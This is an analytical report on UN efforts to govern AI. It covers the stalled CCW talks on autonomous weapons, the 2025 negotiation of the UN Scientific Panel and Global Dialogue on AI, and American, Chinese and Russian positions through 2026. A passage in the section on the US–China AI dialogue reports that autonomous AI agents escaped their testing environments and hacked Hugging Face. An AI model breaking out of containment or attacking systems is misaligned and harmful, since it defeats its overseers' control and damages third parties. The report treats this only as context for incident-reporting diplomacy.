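The 2023 resolution did not call for negotiations, as Computer Weekly noted. Many governments complained in their submissions for the Secretary-General's report that the expert group had made no notable progress after years of work, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The Assembly responded in 2024 by calling the New York consultations, held over two days in May 2025. For the first time, all UN members could take part in talks on the subject as equals, including the more than 60 that do not belong to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots counted 96 states there, about as many as had attended the informal Geneva meetings a decade earlier, despite the wider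 invitation.

The consultations covered human rights and ethics as well as the law of war, but they were informal and had no text to negotiate. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots urged governments to meet again in New York and adopt a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. Governments did neither, and in resolution 80/57 the Assembly "encourages States to conduct further exchanges" without setting a date, place or format.

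### Why the majority kept deferring to Geneva

Oddly, more than 150 governments used the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to ask for progress in the CCW, where any party can block a decision. In resolution 80/57 the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons in the context of the CCW, encouraged more states to join that convention, and praised the expert group's "substantial progress". It also called on the CCW parties to complete the set of elements, but created nothing that could take over if they failed.

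Timing was part of the reason. The expert group had a mandate until 2026, and its text was finally improving. At its September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. A second track in New York would have supported Russia's complaint about undermining the CCW and given other states an excuse to stop making concessions in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots, though "extremely disappointed" by the result, described it as an attempt to support the group's work without prejudging the outcome.

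The sponsors also wanted a large majority. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put the number of countries that had expressed support for a binding instrument at 130, compared with the 164 that voted for resolution 80/57. A text that opened treaty negotiations would probably have lost some 30 votes, though it would still have passed. Austria and its co-sponsors chose a milder text that would win more votes, presumably because they lacked the cooperation of military powers and a narrower win would not have secured it.

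The Assembly went further in December 2016, when it voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The following July, 122 states adopted the treaty, but the nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks and none of them has joined. This is a discouraging example for governments that want rules on autonomous weapons to apply to the countries building such weapons.

A majority could also force negotiations inside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General must call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, meaning at least 65, agree. By the campaign's count, 66 had already endorsed the expert group's text as a basis for negotiation, though some of them might hesitate to force a conference on the United States and Russia. The consensus rule for adopting protocols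 rests on the same article, so a state that failed to prevent the conference could still block the protocol.

In October 2026, 163 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), seven more than in the committee vote the year before, but this did not change the outcome in Geneva. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that states committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW. He thought a new "Oslo Process", named after the cluster munitions talks, would depend on what the CCW produced in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority had the will to move. The second condition seems harder to meet, since supporters of a treaty have had the votes for years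 without making that move.

### Is an ignored treaty better than none?

The three treaties count in favour of majority voting even if powerful states ignore the result, as sceptics expect. The fair comparison is with what the consensus forum was offering at the time: partial restrictions on landmines, another year of discussion on cluster munitions, and nothing on the arms trade. Over 100 states took on obligations under each treaty. China abstained on the arms trade treaty but joined it seven years later, which would have been impossible if states had abandoned the text in March 2013.

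More recent votes support the sceptics' view. A government that loses 166 to 5 suffers some embarrassment, but the vote has little effect if the government has stopped minding. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1. The United States cast the one vote against a text that states had adopted without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択* (2026), a Japanese news report. This kind of division is not unusual in disarmament. The United Nations reported that only 14 of the committee's 63 texts passed without a vote in 2025. That is 22%, far below the Assembly's usual share.

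How much an absent power matters depends on who has to act. Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, all heavily mined, joined the landmine ban, and clearing a field in Cambodia makes it safe whether or not the United States has signed. A treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve less without the few armed forces that lead in developing them, although it could still restrain buyers and make exports harder to justify. Some of the AI bodies' work can go ahead without the United States. A majority can keep the Panel reporting and the Dialogue meeting, and a country with no AI industry can use the evidence without American consent. But if states wanted the companies building the most advanced systems to disclose more or accept limits, they would need the cooperation of the governments with jurisdiction over those companies, which they could not secure by outvoting Washington.

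## Negotiating the AI panel and dialogue in 2025, and who can block what

The Panel and the Dialogue began as proposals from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up this group in 2023, according to *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, from the think tank IISD. The advisers reported in September 2024. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that they wanted a scientific panel similar to those on climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. Also that September, governments committed to both bodies in the Global Digital Compact but left the design for later. In November 2024 the General Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead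 talks on the design, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

In March 2024 the Assembly had already adopted resolution 78/265, a general text on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States sponsored under President Biden. The resolution that founded the Panel and the Dialogue cites 78/265, but the earlier text set up no institutions, so American sponsorship of it is no evidence of American support for the Panel and the Dialogue.

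### Eight months of drafts

Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain facilitated the negotiations by drafting a text, hearing objections and redrafting it. The schedule on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists twelve meetings with governments between January and June 2025. Companies, researchers and campaign groups got two sessions. Rahimi-Midani (2025) complained in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* that these lasted only a couple of hours each.

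| Draft | Who sits on the Panel and who chooses them | Governments' link to the Panel | Political text expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Independent experts, number open; a selection committee oversees nominations | None specified | "Non-binding outputs" |
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | Election of the advisers | Co-Chairs' summary only |
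| First revision, 15 May | 40 experts, chosen by an appointment committee of 20 | A "Plenary on AI" of governments, meeting twice a year | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | 40 experts on the Secretary-General's list, appointed by the Assembly | One exchange a year with the Assembly | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | 40 from the Secretary-General's list, at most two per nationality | Up to two exchanges a year | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
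| Fourth revision, 17 July | 40 from the Secretary-General's list, at most two per affiliation | Up to two exchanges a year | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | 40 from the Secretary-General's list, at most two per nationality or affiliation | Up to two exchanges a year | "Common understandings" |

### How close governments should be to the scientists

The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that speaks jointly with China at the UN, wanted a panel organised like the UN's climate panel. In February the Group of 77 (2025) proposed a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists. In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the facilitators instead suggested open nominations under a selection committee. The Group of 77 (2025) replied on 14 March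 that it "strongly rejects" that committee. It argued that a panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and that governments supply the legitimacy.

Tony Oweke of Kenya's UN mission was the bloc's lead negotiator, according to *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025). He has since joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which published his account, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He recalls that developing countries wanted more influence over nominations and "a tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. The richer states "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

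"Tenuous" understates what the bloc had asked for. It wanted a plenary of governments and a bureau elected by them, which would have put states in charge of the organisation, if not of the science. Oweke may be describing what was left of the demand by the summer. He accepts the other side's main point, that too much government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, but adds that complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to the people meant to use them.

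The facilitators tried several compromises. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), from a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, describes a panel with two layers. Experts appointed by the Secretary-General would have controlled the research and reports, and a larger group elected by the Assembly would have contributed to them. In May the facilitators moved closer to the developing countries' position. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes how the new Plenary on AI would have discussed the Panel's work and given it input. The Plenary would also have elected half of the committee that appointed the Panel's members, and the Secretary-General would have named the other half.

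On 4 June, after this plenary had been in the draft for 20 days, the facilitators deleted it together with the appointment committee and added the word "non-prescriptive" to the description of the Panel's report, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In a covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called the changes "bridging proposals". At first the changes did not win over the Group of 77 and China, which declared that it could not support the draft, as the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital reported in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Global Partners Digital was unhappy for the opposite reason, because it thought that the new appointment process gave states too much power.

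Some smaller concessions followed. The Panel's exchanges with the Assembly went from one a year to as many as two, and the facilitators expanded the passages on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In July they dropped the reference to candidates nominated by governments, but it returned in the final text, which asks the Secretary-General to give such nominations "due consideration" but leaves him free to choose other candidates.

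Governments agreed more easily on keeping the Panel independent of other institutions. According to Oweke, there was wide support for protecting it from big technology companies, and governments also wanted to protect it from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. In March the facilitators had named three UN bodies to support the Panel, including the new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but by June all three names were gone. The final text instead spreads the work across the UN system.

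The developing countries could have won the argument about the plenary by voting. Their bloc has 134 of the Assembly's 193 members, more than the two thirds needed even for an important question, if they all turn up and vote together. That unity is far from assured, since Paraguay belongs to the bloc and voted against the Panel's members in February 2026. But if an ordinary majority had been enough, the bloc could have won despite many defections. It settled for consensus anyway, probably because it wanted money, training and computing power from the states it would have outvoted.

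Losing the plenary probably made the Panel harder to block. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries, and Oweke himself notes that this has become harder as climate change has grown more politicised. An AI panel on the same model might have given delegations a text to fight over every year. The plenary in the May draft could comment on the Panel's work but not approve its reports, and as a body of the Assembly it would presumably have voted by majority. It would still have been one more place to cause delay. Without a plenary, though, governments may find it easier to ignore reports they had no part in.

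### The exclusion of military AI

The facilitators' February paper contained no limit on military subjects. The second revision, which the UN General Assembly published on 4 June, used the words "non-military domain" only in the preamble's description of the Global Digital Compact. On 24 June the facilitators applied the limit to the resolution itself, stating that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) listed this as an addition. In July the facilitators extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and that wording remained almost unchanged.

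The last step matters because the final wording makes it very hard for the Panel's members to argue that they can later study military AI on their own initiative. They might have argued this if the resolution alone had avoided military AI.

Global Partners Digital objected that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications, even where they affect human rights. The objection is fair, because a traffic planner or an artillery officer could use the same model to recognise vehicles in aerial pictures, and the resolution contains no test for when such a model falls outside the Panel's remit. The Panel could use the exclusion to avoid awkward subjects, or it could assess the model's general abilities and leave readers to infer the military uses.

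At the adoption in August, Russia's delegate said both bodies' work should be "strictly limited" to non-military AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). He argued that other forums were already dealing with the most relevant military questions, "first and foremost" the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons. This limit would keep the subject of autonomous weapons in a forum where Russia has a veto.

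A less cynical case for the exclusion is also possible: by leaving out the subject to which the military powers were readiest to object, the facilitators made the rest easier to agree on. If the Panel had been free to assess autonomous weapons, the Geneva dispute would have carried over to New York, and the founding resolution would have been unlikely to pass without a vote. Later in 2025, the United States and Russia both voted against an Assembly resolution on military uses of AI.

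### From a resolution to common understandings

Governments disagreed most visibly over whether the Dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. In February the Group of 77 had asked for policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. In May the facilitators proposed that the Co-Chairs consult on a declaration whenever the Dialogue met in New York. In June the facilitators replaced this with a proposal for a "substantive chapter" on AI in the review of the Global Digital Compact. Three weeks later they suggested a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be ready before the review.

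The idea of a resolution "proved to be a contentious point", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). In the fourth revision, the facilitators replaced it with "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration", which companies and other groups could also endorse. The declaration would have been an input to the review.

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed this version under a silence procedure until one o'clock the next afternoon. The draft would count as agreed unless a government objected before the deadline, so for a day any one government could block agreement, much as it can in the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva. At least one government evidently objected, because the facilitators produced a fifth revision, dated 1 August, which is attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President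 of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025). The United States is an obvious candidate, given what its delegate later told the Assembly about this paragraph. But the Group of 77 also had complaints, and several governments may have objected.

The final text replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and dropped the declaration, keeping only the common understandings that it was supposed to reflect. It also moved the task from the facilitators of the Compact's review to the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. CADE considered this the most significant change from the July draft. In the weapons talks, the CCW parties had made similar edits in 2021, when they removed "negotiate" and "instrument" from a draft mandate. The consultations on AI are still meant "to agree", however, so governments will have to try to reach agreement.

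### Adoption without a vote

Mwaniki reported that Kenya's ambassador recalled his colleagues having to step in "on many occasions" to resolve stalemates. On 26 August, the presiding officer asked whether he could assume that the Assembly wished to adopt the draft, heard no objection, and declared it adopted.

Delegations then explained what they disliked. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, which puts a state's disagreement on record without preventing adoption. Mwaniki's report that all 193 members "unanimously agreed" therefore slightly overstates the agreement. The European Union found the process "tougher than expected" and was not entirely satisfied with the text. Britain regretted that nobody could say what the new bodies would cost, and warned that the limit of two members per nationality did not entitle any country to a place on the Panel.

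Iran said that four demands of the developing countries had been "largely disregarded": a plenary, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for people from developing countries. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it would compromise on its core priorities, which included "a clear outcome for the dialogue".

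The United States thanked the facilitators for steering the text to consensus but objected to much of it. Its delegate dissociated the country from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. On paragraph 8, she argued that it was not necessary "to agree to areas of common understanding" and that doing so was inconsistent with open and frank discussion. This argument has some merit, since officials who know that a text will follow may read out prepared positions and avoid thinking aloud. Global Partners Digital had also wanted the Dialogue to avoid purely state-negotiated outcomes, but its concern was the exclusion of civil society rather than American sovereignty.

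Despite these objections, the United States let the AI resolution pass without asking for a vote.

### What the resolution requires

Six paragraphs of the founding resolution determine most of what governments can and cannot control:

- Paragraph 1 covers the Panel's yearly "non-prescriptive" report. Governments can express views in the exchanges with the Panel's chairs, but their approval is not necessary.
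- Paragraph 3 covers the Panel's appointment by the Assembly.
- Paragraph 7 lets the Assembly's president appoint the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, who choose the main topics as well as writing the summary.
- Paragraph 8 sends the common understandings, once governments have agreed on them, to the review of the Global Digital Compact.
- Paragraph 10 asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates".
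- Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference during that review, in the session that opens in September 2027.

The resolution has no rules on how the Panel should draft its report or settle disagreements among its members. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". This left the experts to work out their own methods.

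The funding plans were equally vague. Just before the adoption, a UN official told the Assembly that part of the work would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. These sums did not cover travel, which the UN expected donors to pay for, or many of the meetings, whose format was still undecided. The official also warned that the UN could carry out the work only if it had enough cash. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, pointed out that the UN's digital office had only a handful of secure posts and depended heavily on voluntary funding. They wanted strict vetting of donors to stop technology companies from buying influence over the bodies meant to study them.

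### Who can stop what

The table compares the two tracks at each stage. The Co-Chairs' summary and the common understandings have separate rows because they follow different rules.

| Stage | AI bodies: who decides, and how | Can one state stop it? | CCW: who decides, and how | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The Co-Chairs choose the Dialogue's topics; the Panel plans its own work | No | The expert group adopts its agenda by consensus | Yes |
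| Membership | The Secretary-General proposes the Panel's members; the Assembly appoints them, by majority if there is a vote | No | Every party may send a delegation | No |
| Report | The Panel's 40 experts, by their own methods | No | The expert group, by consensus | Yes |
| Summary of discussions | The Co-Chairs, on their own authority | No | The chair may issue a personal summary | No |
| Outcome text | Governments must "agree" on common understandings; no voting rule | Probably, if the Co-Chairs want everyone's agreement | The parties, by consensus | Yes |
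| Renewal | The Assembly, by majority if there is a vote | No | The parties, by consensus | Yes |
| Budget | The Assembly, by two thirds if there is a vote; voluntary donors | No, but a large contributor can withhold money | The parties set meeting days by consensus and share the costs | Yes |

The AI bodies can set their agendas, publish the Panel's report and issue the Co-Chairs' summary without governments' approval. Governments do have to approve the Panel's members, but a single objector has little power over the choice, as the United Nations account of the February 2026 vote illustrates. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about one candidate, nominated by Russia, because of his links to Russian state institutions. It could not remove him because the Assembly decided on the list as a whole, so it abstained, and he joined the Panel with the other 39 members.

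Open membership is part of the CCW's problem, because each participating delegation has a veto. The Panel has only 40 members, and they cannot, at least formally, block anything on behalf of a government.

Paragraphs 8 and 12 give governments a role again, but under different rules. The Assembly would decide whether to continue the bodies under paragraph 12, and a majority there can outvote an objector. The common understandings under paragraph 8 are easier to block. The resolution does not specify whether "agree" means all governments, most of them, or those that take part in the consultations. Such consultations normally have no voting procedure, so the Co-Chairs will probably look for a text to which nobody objects. If they cannot find one, supporters could put their own draft to the Assembly, but a resolution adopted by majority would be "common" only in a loose sense.

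The two tracks also differ in what happens if governments make no decision. The expert group's mandate ends if the CCW parties cannot agree to renew it. The resolution that founded the Panel and the Dialogue sets no expiry date for either, and the current Panel members' terms run until February 2029. In early June the facilitators wrote that the bodies "shall be reviewed", but they later changed this to say that the Assembly "may" decide on their continuation. If the Assembly made no decision in 2027, supporters could argue that both bodies continue. Opponents could reply that a clause about "continuation" would be pointless unless the bodies needed permission to continue, but the supporters' reading fits the word "may" better.

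Failure at one stage is also less likely to disrupt the others in the AI process than in Geneva. The Panel can publish and the Dialogue can meet even if governments never agree on any common understanding. But both would then look less useful, which could matter when the Assembly considers their future.

Money is the main exception. The Assembly's budget committee usually works by consensus, though it can vote, and no state can formally veto the budget. But the United States is the largest contributor, and a contributor can do more damage to a body that runs on existing resources by paying late or not at all than by voting against it. Donations can cover some of the shortfall, at some risk to the Panel's independence.

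### Whether the comparison is fair

Someone might object that the two processes are not comparable, because the CCW parties can adopt binding protocols and the AI bodies cannot adopt any law. The American delegation made a point of calling the Panel "non-binding". On this view, governments gave up their vetoes over the AI bodies because there was nothing worth vetoing, so the relaxed procedure is no achievement.

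The objection is right about the stakes, but the history of the weapons talks does not fit it very well. The expert group cannot make law either. States there mostly blocked or cut things that had no legal force: an agenda, a political declaration, paragraphs of a report, the number of meeting days. The climate panel, which also makes no law, has trouble with approval too. States evidently use a veto on non-binding texts when the procedure gives them one.

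A defender of the objection could answer that states resist these small steps because they lead towards a treaty. On this view, Russia and the United States feared the instrument that might follow the guiding principles, not the principles themselves. This is probably true, and it applies to the AI bodies as well. Governments fought over paragraph 8 even though neither the proposed resolution nor the declaration would have been binding. The advisory body had imagined a dialogue that worked towards a global framework, so opponents of such a framework had good reason to weaken the first text that moved towards one.

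It is fair to compare where one government can stop the work in each track, because both have produced fights over texts without legal force, and only in the Geneva weapons talks could a lone objector be sure of winning them. But the AI track might lose this protection against a single country's veto if its mandate became more ambitious. If governments ever asked the Dialogue to draft binding rules on AI, the states with the most to lose would probably make consensus a condition of negotiating, as the United States did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

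## The positions of the United States, China and Russia from September 2025

The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote on 26 August 2025. On 24 September, a White House official told the Security Council that his government "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI. In February 2026, American diplomats forced a vote on the Panel's members, and China and Russia voted in favour. In the weapons talks, by contrast, the United States and Russia have together resisted a treaty.

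American policy changed little over that month, since the American delegate had already objected to the common understandings in August. Oddly, she did not ask for a vote. Fear of losing was probably not the reason, because her country had called a vote on another text that same morning and lost 114 to 1. More likely, the United States held back since the facilitators had weakened the AI text over eight months, partly to satisfy Washington, and a government that takes concessions and then votes no will get fewer of them next time. That reason did not apply to the list of Panel members, which the Secretary-General had drawn up and the United States had not bargained over. The White House may also have been less accommodating than the diplomats who handled the resolution.

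The UN launched the Dialogue during the Assembly's opening week in September 2025, but Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, gave the main American statement on AI that week in the Security Council. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* says the United States considers the UN the wrong venue, wants countries to keep control of their own AI policies, and would work with like-minded nations instead. Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* quotes Kratsios as rejecting efforts to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", and adds that many governments, including China's, supported the UN's plans. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, says he spoke for less than five minutes in a "respectful but firm tone".

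Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has the power to control anything, so Kratsios was rejecting something the Assembly had not created. But the American mission at the UN has since generalized his argument. According to Reaching Critical Will, one of the mission's standard positions is that no international body can impose global governance regimes that constrain AI.

### The vote on the Panel's members

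The Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 names on 12 February 2026, and the United States requested a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia, China and many developing countries, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

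Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate who accused the UN of overreach, spoke "with sovereignty in mind". She wanted the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Her argument is weak as a legal claim. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss a very wide range of subjects, the United States had itself sponsored an Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and a panel that summarises research does not regulate anybody. The argument is more reasonable as a view about where a UN short of cash should spend its time.

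She also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The Associated Press counted two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, and one Russian, Andrei Neznamov, on the 40-member Panel. It also has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The three Chinese and Russian members cannot dictate a report, but they might be able to soften one if the Panel works by consensus.

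Finally, she complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Secretary-General António Guterres said he had selected them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO, its educational and scientific body. His account identifies the reviewers but not the reasons for choosing these 40. Britain voted for the list, and its delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures, the United Nations reported.

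Ukraine, which abstained because of Neznamov, had a much narrower objection. Its delegate supported the Panel but saw a potential conflict of interest in Neznamov's membership, saying that he had a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine also joined the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel, as did Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. A government that disliked only the selection of members could also have welcomed the Panel. Lovelace's speech suggested that the United States was unlikely to accept a different panel, although its objection to the Panel "as currently constituted" might imply otherwise.

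Other delegations were more upset by the request for a vote than by the American position, which they already knew. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter", and Mexico regretted a vote on the whole list. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly had appointed an American and a Mexican to a UN oversight unit without a vote, so the United States was not opposing UN appointments in general.

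### The American alternative

By June 2026 the United States could offer an alternative to UN governance. On 25 and 26 June the State Department held the second summit of Pax Silica, a group it had launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI equipment and rare earths. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the summit that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN or in China's planned AI organisation. His colleague Jacob Helberg promoted "innovation sovereignty", the idea that a country should aim to contribute to new breakthroughs with trusted partners instead of trying to build every layer of the technology at home.

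The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Ten new partners, including Germany and the European Union, joined Pax Silica itself. The ten also included Costa Rica, whose ambassador had led the talks with Spain's ambassador on the founding resolution, and El Salvador, whose ambassador would co-chair the UN Dialogue ten days later. Plainly these governments did not think they had to choose between Pax Silica and the UN process. Pax Silica also does a different job from the UN bodies. Its first funding round, for agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, is meant to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

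In July the United States attended the Dialogue in Geneva, but at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech that Tanner and colleagues summarize as covering AI adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". The United States could easily have boycotted the meeting, but sending an official let it state its case and hear what others wanted without giving the meeting much prestige.

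The gap between Washington and other governments became clearer in September. On 21 September, 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI. Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States stayed out. President Trump then told the General Assembly to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the White House and its allies were isolated in insisting that development must accelerate without government ground rules.

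Two days after the 20-nation call, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. At the meeting, Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is a better argument than the one about overreach. Kratsios was conceding that talking is harmless in itself and objecting to where it leads, and the 20 governments had just shown that some participants did want to go further.

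At the same meeting, the heads of two leading American AI companies asked for more international cooperation than their government wants. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for assessing the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to check one another's compliance, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Companies may ask for global rules partly because they expect to shape them, or because they expect none soon, but the American government can no longer present its position simply as a defence of its industry against the UN.

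### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's position has been steadier. The United Nations reported that after the February vote, China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire computing power, skills and institutions. The Panel can assess what these countries lack, but it has no money or staff to provide it. The request still suits China, because it appeals to the developing countries that China speaks jointly with at the UN and draws attention away from the risks of the most powerful systems. Many governments also want capacity-building. In the consultations before the July Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank it first, while most other groups put safety first.

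China does not reject oversight the way the United States does. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework. That cautious description does not specify what China would let an overseer inspect.

Ten days after the UN Dialogue, China opened its own annual AI conference in Shanghai, where President Xi Jinping gave the opening address. Guterres attended, as did the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. The closing statement, published by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), supports the Dialogue and the Panel "in playing their due roles" and calls for a central role for the UN. It also discusses risks at some length, calling for leading companies to give their models "necessary guardrails" and for AI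 always to remain under human control. As a chair's statement, it did not bind the participants or China itself.

Twenty-nine countries used the occasion to sign an agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Tanner and colleagues. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the previous year's conference, and later in 2025 Xi promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, part of which the United States skipped. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai. In the chair's statement, China calls it the world's first intergovernmental organisation on AI and says it will be open to all countries. Its main purpose is to help developing countries build their AI industries and their capacity to govern AI. Its principles include respect for national sovereignty and "the diversity of civilizations", phrases that China often uses to discourage outside criticism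 of how states govern themselves.

Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. They have a point, but how much WAICO competes with the UN depends on the task. Nothing in WAICO's stated aims resembles the Panel's scientific assessments. It overlaps more with the Dialogue, especially on capacity-building. If China provides computing power and training through Shanghai, developing countries will have less reason to press for them in New York, where the resolution supplied no money. The Dialogue could then lose the subject that most of its members care about. But the UN has all the countries that WAICO lacks. WAICO's 29 signatories are a modest start for an event attended by representatives of more than 100 countries and organisations, and fewer than the 35 that signed the American statement in June.

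### The US–China AI dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China set up their own AI dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". An incident in July helps explain this focus. Autonomous AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Whatever it thinks of the UN, each government has an interest in hearing quickly if a system developed in the other country escapes control.

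At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether this bilateral arrangement was closer to the American model and marked a change in China's position. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should still be the "main channel" and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He avoided the second half of the question, whether the bilateral channel could suffice as a framework for global governance.

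The two tracks compete to some extent. At the Security Council meeting, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio had asked for a common international definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. If the United States and China agree on a definition between themselves, other countries may have to adopt it or do without one. Dealing directly with China also lets the United States answer the charge that it refuses to cooperate, without conceding anything to the UN.

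However, the United States and China can use a direct channel to discuss serious security failures that neither is likely to describe at a meeting of 193 states. Tanner and colleagues note that the Panel itself estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Private agreement between rivals has also led to a wider agreement before. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew partly out of identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted to the disarmament negotiations in Geneva. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the UN processes are where the smaller arrangements "might eventually meet". For now the bilateral channel probably draws some attention away from the UN bodies but has little other effect on them, since the United States would not have brought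 its incident reports to the Dialogue anyway.

### Russia's version of support

Russia voted for the Panel's members in February, and one of its nationals sits on the Panel. On 23 September 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador Alexander Repkin told the Security Council that Russia did not object to multilateral dialogue on AI, even on military uses, so long as it was inclusive, between states and based on consensus. He said these principles should ensure that every member state's interests count. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported the speech in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026).

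Repkin was speaking about AI and security and did not demand changes to the Dialogue. But his conditions would not fit it well, because companies and campaign groups take part and the Co-Chairs can publish their summary without states' consent. He also complained that Western states dominate the Security Council and hold summits on military AI without inviting most developing countries. He preferred specialised forums, including the CCW expert group, where Russia has a veto, and he praised that group's September report.

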